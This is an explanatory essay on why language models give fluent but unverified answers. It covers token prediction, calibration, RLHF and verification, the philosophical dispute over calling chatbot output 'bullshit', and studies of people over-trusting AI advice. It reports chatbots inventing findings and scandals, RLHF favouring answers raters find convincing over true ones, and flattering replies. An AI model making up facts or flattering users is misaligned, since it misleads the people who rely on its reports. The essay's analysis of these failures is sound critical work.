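# Why language models produce fluent but unverified text: bullshit, consistency and falsifiability

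## How a language model produces an answer, and what it takes to verify one

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini use language models to write their answers, one predicted piece at a time. The answers are nearly always grammatical and to the point. Many are also true, but some are false, and a false answer usually reads just like a true one. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

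Researchers disagree about how to interpret this. Some philosophers hold that language models bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, which is to produce speech without concern for whether it is true. Others think this description is wrong. Some computer scientists treat false answers as a familiar kind of statistical error, and some look for agreement between repeated answers as a possible sign of truth. One view in the philosophy of science is that a claim deserves credit only if something could have refuted it.

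### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be short words, parts of longer words, punctuation marks or a few digits. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In training, developers run the model over an enormous body of writing, compare its prediction at each position with the token that actually followed, and adjust the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token. It is about 0.7 if that probability was 50% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. The penalty therefore depends on how well the model predicted what the writer wrote, regardless of whether it was true.

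Multiplying the forecasts together gives the probability of a whole answer:

p(answer | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a function that takes a prompt and returns a probability distribution over all possible output texts. The model therefore does not contain one answer to a question, and the user sees a single sample from the distribution.

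Suppose someone asks a language model what year Aldermoor Mill Bridge opened. In this invented example, the bridge is minor, it opened in 1911, and the training text mentions this only once, in a line in a county newsletter. The model has begun its reply with "Aldermoor Mill Bridge opened in" and must now predict the next token. (Real models often split a year into several tokens, but treating it as one doesn't affect the example.) In the training text, phrases like this are almost always followed by a year, so years together get, say, 97% of the probability. The newsletter line has had little effect on the model, which was trained on far more sentences about other bridges, many of them from between the wars. So 1932 might get 12%, 1928 9%, 1934 8%, and the correct year 2%, with the rest spread over a century of other dates.

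On these numbers, the model has a 95% chance of giving a wrong year, even though no single wrong year is likely. It will still give an exact four-digit date, because the form of the sentence is nearly certain even though its content is mostly guesswork. The reader doesn't see the probabilities, so "Opened in 1932" looks the same whether the model gave 1932 a probability of 12% or 99%.

Each new token in a language model's reply depends on those already written. Once a reply about a bridge has reached "opened in", an admission of ignorance is unlikely because it would be an odd way to finish the sentence. The model would have had to start declining to answer before that point. After "1932", it may well add that the bridge replaced a timber crossing weakened by floods, a detail that fits the date and makes it look researched.

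A setting called temperature controls how often the model draws less likely answers. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and 1932 is six times as likely as 1911. At T = 0.5 it is 36 times as likely, and at T = 2 only about two and a half times. As T approaches zero, the model returns 1932 every time. Lowering the temperature makes the answer more consistent, which people can easily mistake for reliability.

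In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, the researcher Sam Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper that Illingworth had co-written in 2018, on poetry workshops about environmental change with community groups in Manchester and Bristol. The summary reported that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study was qualitative, never looked at memory and contains no such figure. The summary also dated the paper to 2019. Abstracts usually contain percentages and recent years, so neither error looked out of place. Illingworth caught them only because the paper was Illingworth's own.

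"Hallucination" is a contested word for such errors. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, class it with "confabulation" and "bullshit" as metaphors borrowed from the human mind, and Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* rejects it as a poor metaphor. The definition above doesn't depend on any theory of what happens inside the model. Under that definition, if the draw lands on 1911 by luck, the answer is true but still a hallucination, because nothing supported it.

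### From raw predictor to chatbot

After this training, the model is called a base model, and it continues text. It might follow a question about a bridge with more questions about bridges instead of an answer. Developers therefore train it further. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers then adjust the language model to make answers with high predicted ratings more probable.

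Ratings track truth where the rater can check it. For Aldermoor Mill Bridge a hurried rater cannot, and chooses between a tidy sentence with a date in it and an admission of ignorance. If raters lean towards the date, RLHF makes dates more probable; if their instructions favour the admission, it makes admissions more probable. Either way the training brings in no new evidence about the bridge. It could lift 1932 from 12% to 60% without anyone having learnt anything about when the bridge opened. (Why training so often favours the guess is the business of the statistical view of false answers.)

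Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This helps with a sum or a logic puzzle because each written step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next, so a long calculation turns into many short ones. But the opening year of a bridge cannot be calculated. Reasoning might narrow the range if the question mentions a detail such as reinforced concrete, or it might produce a remark that the bridge is obscure and the date uncertain, but it might equally produce a plausible argument for a specific year, such as 1932.

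Search tools change more. The system sends a query and pastes the pages it finds into the prompt, and the model predicts its answer from text that now includes them. If the county newsletter is among them, the probability of 1911 may rise from 2% to nearly 100%. Scientific American says of chatbots that "nothing about the process checks whether the text is true". That is right about plain next-token prediction and needs only slight qualification when a search tool has added a relevant document to the prompt. The search may return a page that is wrong or about a different Mill Bridge, and what the model writes about the page is still a prediction that may not match what the page says.

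### Fluent, consistent, calibrated, true, verified

Several words that people use almost interchangeably to praise an answer mean very different things, as the bridge example shows.

An answer is fluent if it is well formed and fits the question, whether or not it is true. Aldermoor Mill Bridge opened in 1911, but the false answer "Aldermoor Mill Bridge opened in 1932" is still fluent. A villager's handwritten note reading "brige opend 1911 i think" is not fluent, although it is true.

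Consistency is agreement among several samples from one model, and consistent answers can be wrong. At a temperature near zero, the model gives the same wrong date, 1932, in all of a hundred samples. The same can happen at ordinary temperatures if a guidebook once misprinted the date and fifty websites copied it, because nearly all the training text about the date would then repeat the error. A model at T = 1 whose answers scatter over forty different years will sometimes give the right one. The view that consistent answers are more likely to be true is a claim about averages, so these individual cases don't refute it.

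A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer, and calibrated answers can still be mostly wrong. Suppose a model gives the answer 1932 with 12% confidence, and 12% of all its answers at that confidence are right. The model is perfectly calibrated at that level, even though 88% of those answers are false.

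Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models answering in a word or a sentence were reliably close to calibrated, although nobody had trained them to be. They measured a model's confidence from its answers instead of asking it for a number. For each question, they drew many samples at temperature T = 1 and had another language model reduce each one to a short answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. The model's confidence was the share of samples that gave the most common answer. They tested models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on four sets of questions.

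The paper's explanation starts from the training penalty. Suppose that on questions where a model puts 70% on its top answer, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering that probability slightly in all such cases would reduce the penalty, so training should produce this easy improvement. But the model can make the correction only if, from the first token on, it carries information about how likely it is to end up at each answer. When the answer emerges only at the end of a chain of reasoning, that information may not exist at the start. The theory therefore predicts calibration for base models giving short answers, but does not predict it for models that reason first or have had further training. The experiments agreed with this. Reasoning broke the calibration, and so did instruction tuning by reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes RLHF. Only one step of the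 argument has a full proof, and the others rest on proofs of weaker claims and on the experiments. The chatbots people use have had further training, so the theory's prediction of calibration does not cover them.

The answer is true if the bridge opened in the year stated, no matter what produced the answer or how it reads.

An answer is verified if a person or procedure has checked it against something other than the model's own output. Asking the model whether it is sure, or asking it the same question again, does not count, because both replies come from the same distribution as the first. A reference supplied by the model does not count until someone opens it, because the model can predict a plausible title for a county history as easily as a plausible year. Illingworth asks for the original source every time, which takes about two minutes.

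To verify the bridge's opening date, a checker has to find the newsletter or, better, a newspaper from the week of the opening. The checker then has to confirm that the record is about this Mill Bridge, that the date is for the opening and not the start of construction, and that the source did not get the date from a chatbot. Even then, the newsletter could contain a misprint, so a verified answer can still be false, just as the lucky draw of 1911 was true but unverified. Verification creates a chance to catch a wrong answer, and a check is stronger the more likely it is to catch one. A proof checker, a program that tests every step of a formal mathematical proof, is extremely likely to catch an error, while a glance at a second website is much less likely to.

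### How people take answers that sound right

Readers rarely make these checks, and experiments suggest that being given an answer makes them less cautious. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 3,132 participants. The researchers asked each participant six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They picked details too minor to appear much in online text, similar to the bridge example, and the model they used got almost all of the questions wrong.

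In the first experiment, with 314 people, participants declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult the model. In a repeat with 310 people, which used wrong answers the model had written in advance, the rates were 44% and 3%. The next experiment, with 812 people, also measured confidence and accuracy. Among those with no money at stake, access to the model raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 and cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%.

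Financial incentives helped only a little. Other participants in that experiment gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. With access to the model, they were right 17% of the time and declined 2% of the time, so they lost about six cents a question. They would have lost nothing by declining every question. In the last experiment, with 853 people, the advice appeared on the screen without participants asking for it. Among those with no money at stake, refusals fell from 35% without the advice to 1% with it.

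These experiments varied access to advice but not its style, so they don't show how much of the effect is due to fluency. A study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar comes closer to measuring this. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that 477 participants questioned what they believed was a new health assistant and received false information in a more or less conversational style. The more conversational style made the false claims more credible, even the claim that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. Some participants also saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button that checked the claim, and some could choose whether to click it. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked, and trust fell only among participants who clicked. Those who chose to click may have been more doubtful to begin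 with, so the optional button's effect is hard to separate from the effect of their earlier doubt.

Both studies used wrong answers, so they show that people readily believe false text, but they don't measure how well people can tell it from equally polished true text. People probably can't usually tell the difference, at least on subjects they don't know, because of how models write answers. When asked for a year, a model that has learned it and a model that is guessing write the same sentence except for the number, and a reader who needed to ask can't judge whether the number is right.

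Three questions remain. When a model gives the wrong year, 1932, do its internal states still contain some trace of the right year, or of its lack of evidence? When several answers agree, how strong is the evidence that they are correct? And what should a reader do about claims that, unlike the age of a bridge, no one can easily look up?

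## The view that language models bullshit

One philosophical account of what a model does when it answers "1932" comes from *On Bullshit* (Frankfurt, 2005), a short book whose text dates from 1986. Frankfurt asked what we accuse people of when we say they are bullshitting. Other writers later applied his answer to chatbots, and they disagree mostly about which parts of it a machine can satisfy.

### Frankfurt's bullshitter

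Frankfurt's central example is a story about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Fania Pascal, who knew him in Cambridge in the 1930s, had just had her tonsils out and croaked that she felt like a run-over dog. Wittgenstein replied in disgust that she didn't know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt doubts that it happened quite this way but takes the complaint at face value. As Wittgenstein saw it, Pascal was at fault for giving a description without even trying to get it right. She wasn't lying, because she did feel awful, and she hadn't made a careless slip either. Frankfurt takes such "indifference to how things really are" to be the essence of bullshit.

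A liar has to keep track of the truth. To deceive someone about when a bridge opened, the liar needs a belief about the right year and has to make the false year fit whatever else the listener knows. A bullshitter has more freedom and can invent the context too, as a model might when it makes up an opening date and adds that floods had weakened an earlier timber crossing. Both pretend to be reporting the truth, but the liar hides an attempt to lead the listener away from the facts, while the bullshitter hides a lack of interest in whether the statements are true. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who praises the Founding Fathers mainly to look like a patriot and doesn't much care what the audience believes about American history.

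Bullshit can be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing but is still fake because of how it was made. This is a process-based account, which defines bullshit by how a statement is produced rather than by features of the statement itself. A speaker who picks a date because it sounds right is therefore bullshitting even if the date is correct.

Frankfurt thinks bullshit is a greater enemy of truth than lying. A liar still responds to the facts, whereas the habit of ignoring them can wear away a person's ability to attend to them. Frankfurt also says that people bullshit whenever circumstances make them talk about things they don't know. Chatbots are constantly in this position because their developers expect them to answer nearly any question.

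Frankfurt's essay is ambiguous in a way that matters a great deal for machines. He calls indifference the essence of bullshit, but he also writes that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about what they are up to. Pascal fits the first description but hardly fits the second, since she surely wasn't trying to convince anyone that she knew how an injured dog feels.

### Soft and hard bullshit

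In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, turned this ambiguity into a distinction between hard and soft bullshit. They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. Hard bullshit is also intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, while soft bullshit is not. They count Pascal's remark and much advertising as soft. Marlboro's advertisements suggested that smokers are as brave as cowboys, but hardly anyone supposes that the advertisers were pretending to believe it.

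Their argument that language models produce at least soft bullshit runs roughly as follows.

1. An utterance is bullshit if its producer is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. A producer that has no intention of conveying truths is indifferent in this sense. It doesn't need to have an attitude of indifference.
3. A language model either has intentions or has none.
4. If it has none, it has no intention of conveying truths.
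5. If it has some, they match what its developers designed it to do, which is to produce convincing, humanlike text, whether or not the text is true.
6. Either way, then, the model is indifferent to the truth of its output.
7. Unlike a rock, which has no intentions either, the model produces meaningful sentences that look like claims about the world.
8. So its output is bullshit, including the part that is true.

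Hicks, Humphries and Slater defend premise 5 against the objection that a model trained to produce likely text will often produce true text. If the people who wrote the training data were right more often than chance, true sentences will be more likely continuations than false ones. They answer that human bullshitters also say many true things, which helps make the bullshit convincing, and that a speaker can be right more often than chance without caring about accuracy.

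Hicks and colleagues are more tentative about hard bullshit, which requires something like an intention to deceive. They consider two arguments for ascribing such an intention to ChatGPT. The first is that developers keep adjusting chatbots towards output that passes for human conversation. This resembles selective breeding, and some philosophers of mind hold that selection of this kind can give a thing goals, or something close to intentions. The second relies on Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means ascribing beliefs and desires to a system when that helps to predict what it will do. If either argument works, they say, ChatGPT's goal is to seem like an ordinary conversational partner with beliefs and an agenda. It would then be deceiving people about what it is doing, as Frankfurt's stricter description requires. They add that even if the program intends nothing, a person involved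 often intends to deceive, such as a student who hands in a generated essay to look well read.

This conditional case has a gap, because chatbots often come with a statement of what they are. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) collected companies' notices in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* Google, for example, told users on its Gemini help page that Gemini isn't human and has no thoughts or feelings. A product with such a notice is a poor example of something posing as a person, although Wachter and colleagues also point out that users easily miss these notices and that the same companies describe their models in terms that suggest human intelligence.

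### Why not "lying", "hallucination" or "confabulation"

Hicks, Humphries and Slater reject the term "lying" because a lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants someone else to believe. They see no good reason to think that ChatGPT has beliefs that it sets out to share or conceal.

Hicks and colleagues reject the term "hallucination" because it implies perception. Their example in Scientific American is Macbeth, who sees a dagger floating in the air. His eyes normally give him an accurate picture of the world, and on this occasion they have failed. Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT isn't designed to represent the world, so nothing has failed when it writes a falsehood. The technology journalist Benj Edwards prefers "confabulation", which means filling a gap in memory without intending to deceive. They object that this term also suggests something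 exceptional happens when the output is false, even though the model predicts the next token in the same way every time.

That last point describes the procedure correctly but proves less than it seems to. The model follows the same procedure whether it gives one year nearly all the probability or is guessing, but that difference has a lot to do with how likely the answer is to be true. A word for guessing alone would be useful, and "bullshit" can't be that word if it applies to every output.

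Hicks and colleagues also make a practical argument. Investors, policymakers and the public decide how to treat these systems partly on the basis of metaphors, and "hallucination" suggests a machine that is trying to report what it perceives. It also suggests that giving the machine better things to perceive would fix the problem. Hicks and colleagues thought that attempts to do this by connecting chatbots to databases and search engines had largely failed. Their evidence came from 2023, when a link to the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha brought only a moderate improvement on simple questions. This is the weakest part of the practical argument, since search helps a great deal when it finds the right document.

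The *Scientific American* article raises two more worries about psychological words. They encourage people to see a mind in the program, a tendency called the ELIZA effect after a 1960s chatbot. The article cites a Google employee who came to believe that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. Such words may also shift blame for errors from programmers and users to the program. Both worries are reasonable, but the article offers no evidence of how readers respond to either word, and "bullshitter" is also a word for a person. Pantsar and Fabry reject all three terms, including "bullshit".

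### Moving the indifference elsewhere

A year earlier, the biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu had made a similar proposal in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* (2023). Their example is ChatGPT claiming that 2.5 billion people live on Mars. They say this is not a malfunction, because the developers built the program to produce plausible replies and to guess when its data run out. They accept that bullshitting seems to require an intention that the program lacks, but argue that the intention can be its creators'. On their account, algorithms bullshit when their creators design them to impress or persuade people "without taking care to maximize the truth or logical consistency of their output".

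The linguist Mark Liberman reached much the same conclusion, using the phrase "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy", in a post on the blog Language Log named after the Glasgow paper, *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Liberman, 2024). A commenter objected that companies that misrepresent their products are liars, not bullshitters. That may be true of their advertising, but the proxy account is about the chatbot's answers, and a company can be indifferent to whether those are true without lying.

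This version avoids the puzzle about machine minds and puts the responsibility on people who can bear it. But hardly anyone meets its standard of maximising truth. A newspaper editor with a deadline doesn't, and may still care about truth a great deal. If the standard is indifference to truth, as in Frankfurt, the charge depends on what a particular company does, and could be fair to some developers but not others.

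In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (2024), Sarah Fisher, a philosopher at Cardiff University, still focuses on the machine but doesn't appeal to its attitudes. She has two doubts about the Glasgow argument. The first is that indifference may itself be an attitude, which a thing without a mind can't have. The second is that even if a mere lack of concern is enough, a bullshitter also has to be a speaker. Wind in the trees may sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach may happen to spell "hi", but neither has said anything, because saying something normally takes an intention. If models have no intentions, the argument that they are bullshitters may instead show that they aren't speakers.

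Fisher therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" as issuing a claim in response to a fact-seeking prompt "without having assessed that content for truth or falsity". A request for a short story isn't fact-seeking, so made-up events in the reply don't count. The definition depends on how the model is built, specifically whether information that could confirm or refute a claim has any effect on whether the model outputs it, rather than on what the model cares about. According to Fisher, plain next-token prediction includes no such check, so a model that relies on it is bullshitting.

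Fisher thinks language models can stop bullshitting because developers can add a check on the output. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond, although Fisher knew of no such event. ChatGPT described a garden party in the summer of 1992 at which Major lost his footing at the water's edge and ended up soaked but smiling. A month later, ChatGPT replied to the same prompt that no record of the incident existed. This looked like the result of a new check, but Fisher concedes in a footnote that other people could still get false accounts from similar prompts. Because sampling can produce different replies to the same prompt, one reply from each month is very weak evidence of any change.

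The argument depends more on this possibility than on the anecdote. Software could compare a draft with published sources before the user sees it, then delete or flag whatever doesn't match. It could also detect a factual question at the start and send it to a search engine or a calculating program such as Wolfram Alpha. Fisher requires only that the process take some account of truth. The result needn't be true, and even the sources needn't be good, because people who sincerely repeat what they read in a bad newspaper aren't bullshitting.

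### Careless speech and a legal duty

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, of the Oxford Internet Institute, think "bullshit" is a good description of an unconstrained model but an incomplete description of the products people use. Developers add training and filters that push answers towards truth, as well as towards other goals such as helpfulness and safety. The push towards truth may be weak, but it means that truth has some influence on what the system produces.

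They propose the term "careless speech" for replies to factual prompts that an average user would reasonably take as true and that have at least one of seven defects. These include invented facts, reliance on a single school of thought, missing context, no sign of uncertainty, and references that don't support the text. Some of the examples are minor, such as a pirate-style biography of one of the researchers in which ChatGPT got the birthplace wrong. Others could do more damage. When they asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot why Boris Johnson had been indicted, it described a scandal, although he hadn't been indicted. It linked to a real *Financial Times* article about the separate troubles of Johnson and Donald Trump.

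Unlike Frankfurt's account, the list mostly concerns the output, so someone can apply most of it by reading the answer and checking the facts, without asking how the answer was produced. The list is also very broad. A missing reference is enough, so "Aldermoor Mill Bridge opened in 1911", given without a source, counts as careless speech even though it is true. Wachter and colleagues accept that people can reasonably disagree about whether a given answer qualifies.

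The term's purpose helps explain its breadth. Wachter and colleagues worry less about spectacular errors than about small ones that only an expert would notice. These can spread, enter the training data of later models and slowly wear down shared knowledge, while common views crowd out less common ones. Laws on defamation and physical injury deal with harm to identifiable people, but this gradual harm gives no particular person a case to bring. When Wachter and colleagues surveyed European Union law in 2024, they found no general duty to tell the truth. Existing duties mostly applied to certain professions, sectors or public bodies, and seldom to private companies.

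Their best precedent is a German case about search suggestions, an older kind of text prediction. In 2011 the chairman of a food supplement company sued Google because its search box suggested adding "fraud" and "Scientology" when people typed his name. The suggestions reflected what other users had searched for, and two lower courts ruled against him. The Federal Court of Justice ruled for him in 2013, partly because users expect such suggestions to have some real connection with the name they typed. The parallel with a chatbot is close, but the ruling was narrow. It concerned damage to one man's reputation, and it required Google to act only after learning of the problem, with no duty to filter in advance.

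Wachter and colleagues go further and propose a legal duty on providers of both specialised and general-purpose models to minimise careless speech. Providers would have to bring their models closer to reliable sources, draw on a range of views instead of repeating the most frequent one, and report publicly on how they do this. The public would take part in decisions on contentious subjects, and no company or government would become the sole judge of what is true. A regulator would probably find it easier to enforce the reporting than to decide whether a model had become careful enough.

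### From the training goal to the finished system

Most versions of the view infer what a model is like from how developers train it. *The Polite Liar* (2025), for example, claims that a system whose reward function is indifferent to truth "is already bullshitting". The basic training penalty does ignore truth, but it doesn't follow that the finished model does too. A selection process can produce traits it doesn't select for. Natural selection rewards only reproduction, yet it produced people who care about chess. Similarly, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were calibrated, although nobody had trained them to be.

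Hicks and colleagues can reply that good bullshitters know many facts and use them when it helps, so being sensitive to the facts isn't the same as being concerned with truth. Telling the two apart requires cases where the most plausible answer is false, such as a misprinted date that fifty websites have copied. A system that selects text only for its plausibility will repeat the misprint. If a system gives the correct year because one better source supports it, "indifferent to truth" no longer describes it well. Experiments can test for this behaviour, and no description of the training penalty can rule it out in advance.

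Premise 4 is too broad. It seems to avoid the difficulty by counting anything without intentions as indifferent, whatever it does. But a talking clock that announces "ten past four" produces a meaningful sentence and intends nothing, so it would be a soft bullshitter however well it kept time. Hicks and colleagues could answer that clockmakers design clocks to be accurate, and they do appeal to design when they distinguish ChatGPT from pens and dictionaries. In that case their argument depends entirely on design, which is premise 5. Their own account of function then counts against treating the verdict as permanent. If selection for humanlike conversation gives a chatbot the function of seeming human, selection for correct answers gives it, at least in part, the function of being correct.

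Developers can select for correct answers where they have a verifier, a procedure outside the model that can reject wrong ones. For example, they can reward a model only when a proof checker accepts its proof. Where nobody can easily check, they have to rely on what raters find convincing, and *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF is associated with greater indifference to truth. So the charge of soft bullshit may be fair to a model's remarks about obscure bridges but not to its proofs. Where that charge fails, the charge of hard bullshit fails too, because hard bullshit also requires indifference to truth.

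A search tool alone doesn't change the Glasgow researchers' view that language models bullshit. Hicks and colleagues would say that the model uses the pages it finds to make its text more convincing, and that it also writes its search queries by prediction. For Bergstrom and Ogbunu, adding search or rewarding accuracy is evidence that the designers care about the truth, and enough such evidence would clear the designers of bullshitting even if the product still made mistakes.

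On Fisher's account, search can stop a model from bullshitting if the results constrain its answer, but better training can do so only if it leads the model to assess its claims. Strangely, this means a model that was right 99% of the time without checking would still be bullshitting, while one that checked every claim against an unreliable forum would not be. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer would do better to ask how reliable the check was than whether the model was bullshitting.

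Both remedies can reduce careless speech, but neither eliminates it. Training can make false statements rarer, and search can supply the missing references. But the system can also make mistakes when it uses references, as Bing did when it told a story about Boris Johnson and linked to a real newspaper article.

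## The view that bullshit is the wrong description

Critics of the bullshit charge accept that chatbots make things up. Some deny that a modern chatbot is indifferent to truth. Others say that it has no motives and so can't bullshit, or that it can't make the assertions that bullshitting requires. A few would keep the word but use it only for bad answers, whatever process produced them.

### Whether chatbots are indifferent to truth

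David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan answered Hicks, Humphries and Slater in *Cut the crap* (2025). They agree that language models sometimes produce bullshit, but they think the Glasgow account gives the wrong reason. As the philosopher Jeremy Wyatt sets out their case in *Output first* (2026), it is misleading to call many models wholly indifferent to the truth, because developers fine-tune them, or train them further, to favour right answers, and these models appear to track the truth.

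Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, makes a similar point using a compass. The needle responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps people find geographic north because the two directions roughly agree. Similarly, the likeliest word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also completes a true sentence. A reader objected below the article that a compass becomes less accurate closer to the pole. This arguably improves the analogy, because probable text matches true text about Shakespeare but differs from it about Aldermoor Mill Bridge. However, chatbot users have no equivalent of the charts that show navigators how far the needle is off in each place.

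*The Polite Liar* denies that this extra training makes models care about truth in any sense. It argues that RLHF rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which measures truth, so the indifference to truth is in the reward and doesn't require the model to have a mental state. This is too strong, because raters do reward truth when they can check it.

Hicks and colleagues could still say that an accurate model is indifferent to truth, just as a compass that points north isn't concerned with north. But then calling a model indifferent would do very little to help a user decide whether to believe its answers.

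### Bullshitting without a motive

The Bachelor's thesis *Humility and hallucinations* (2026) gives the simplest argument that language models produce bullshit, which is that they have no interest in anything and therefore none in truth. Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, thinks that arguments like this are too hasty. The output may resemble bullshit, but Frankfurt's bullshitter has aims and intentions, and a language model doesn't.

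Routledge explains that the aims matter because Frankfurt was making a moral point. Bullshitters threaten a society's respect for truth because they pursue some other goal without regard to whether what they say is true. Without that ulterior motive, there is nothing to condemn. An actor rehearsing a part and someone singing along to the radio are both indifferent to whether the words are true, but neither is bullshitting.

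The actor is the easier case to answer, because people regularly ask chatbots factual questions and don't ask them of an actor in the middle of a scene. Hicks and colleagues could limit their definition to replies to factual questions, as Fisher does. The moral point is harder to answer. Anyone who defines bullshit without reference to motive has to find some other fault in the result. The obvious one is that people believe false answers, which is serious, but "unreliable" would describe it just as well.

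Gunkel and Coghlan also object that the charge of bullshit treats models too much like people. A human bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true but could have cared, and it is highly contentious whether a language model could care. Wyatt thinks this is a good reason to look for another account, but not a decisive one, since more advanced models might deserve to be described in human terms.

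Sariyar (2026), in *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts*, objects that "bullshit" draws attention to what models lack and away from how people use them. Sariyar proposes instead that models produce the kind of continuation people expect, which keeps an exchange going without reference to truth or intention. This is closer to the Glasgow view than it sounds, because text produced without reference to truth is more or less what Hicks and colleagues mean by soft bullshit. The main difference is that the word "bullshit" expresses disapproval and Sariyar's description does not.

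### Meeting the argument on its own terms

In a longer article, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), Routledge argues that Fisher, Tigard, and Gunkel and Coghlan address the Glasgow argument on its own terms only partly or not at all. This criticism has some merit. The Glasgow argument already allows for models without intentions, so pointing out that they have none doesn't refute it, and offering a new definition of bullshit changes the subject.

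Routledge instead works within their framework and argues that it has implausible implications and incoherent broader aims. Part of the argument concerns what a chatbot is for. Here Routledge draws on the philosopher Larry Wright, who held in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. For example, the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise. Routledge also draws on Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, who tie an artefact's function to a plan for using it.

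Theories of function can disagree about the same chatbot. Suppose a company keeps a chatbot running because customers enjoy talking to it, but tells them to use it for looking up the law. On Wright's theory, its function is to be enjoyable. On a theory of use plans, its function is to help customers look up the law, which requires accuracy. The Glasgow argument relies on the claim that developers design models to produce convincing text, so it depends on a theory of function, and the choice of theory could change whether the argument succeeds.

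Routledge also argues that the label does harm in universities. The shorter Routledge article says the Glasgow researchers hoped the label would put students off using chatbots. It cites a 2025 survey in which 88% of undergraduates had used generative AI for an assessment, up from 53% a year earlier. It also cites a University of Reading study in which researchers submitted AI-written coursework. Markers failed to detect 94% of it and gave it grades about half a classification above the average student's. Routledge concludes that bans will fail, that returning to supervised exams would be a step backwards, and that universities should teach students how the tools work and how to question their output.

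The figures show that a ban would be hard to enforce, but they don't measure how the word "bullshit" affects students. Some might check answers more carefully if their teachers told them to expect bullshit. Routledge prefers narrower terms, such as "botsplaining" for confident but baseless explanations and "botlicking" for flattery. Whether or not these terms catch on, their advantage is that they apply only to some answers.

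### Whether a system that asserts nothing can bullshit

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, has a more radical objection, which is that language models don't assert anything. "Assertion" here is a technical term for speech that passes on knowledge as part of a joint inquiry, with the speaker giving their word. The argument builds on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in a conversation normally cooperate by saying what suits its shared purpose. Almotahari calls the attitude behind this "discursive respect". A speaker who has it gives proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation, and acts on it. The argument runs:

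1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of it.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that the best cases of assertion do.
5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day language models can't make assertions.

Almotahari defends premise 2 by arguing that users don't owe chatbots discursive respect. Someone who walks off while a friend is mid-sentence owes the friend an explanation or an apology, but someone who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is still replying owes it nothing. Respect within a joint project calls for respect in return, since otherwise one partner is free riding on the other. So if chatbots had discursive respect for their users, the users would owe them the same. Some people do feel that they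 should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares this to the discomfort some players feel about hurting a dog in a video game, even though they know it isn't real.

One might reply that models at least make "quasi-assertions", which serve the same function as assertions. The philosophers Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, given that passengers learn the same thing from both. Almotahari answers that passengers can learn from the computer as they learn from a reliable clock, without anyone vouching for the information.

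The argument is most open to attack where it moves from what users owe to what models can do. Almotahari suggests that users owe a model no respect because it can't suffer the harm that disrespect does to people. But a model that worked out what each user wants to know, and stated only what its evidence supports, would do everything for the listener that discursive respect does, even though it might have no feelings to hurt. Almotahari would say that this isn't respect, because it creates no claim to respect in return. A critic can answer that the claim to respect comes from being vulnerable to harm, while passing on knowledge takes only the habit of getting things right for the listener. If so, the example of closing the tab shows that a model has no interests to harm, but not that it can't cooperate.

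Almotahari thinks that calling models bullshitters may even be too charitable. Human bullshitters know that truth is supposed to govern what people assert but ignore that norm, whereas models may not know it. Almotahari draws on the philosopher Michael Dummett's comparison with chess. Someone who could sort final positions into wins and losses, but had no idea that players try to win, wouldn't understand winning. Similarly, understanding truth includes knowing how to aim at it when speaking, and Almotahari argues that nothing without discursive respect knows how to do that. This argument depends on premise 2 and shares its weakness.

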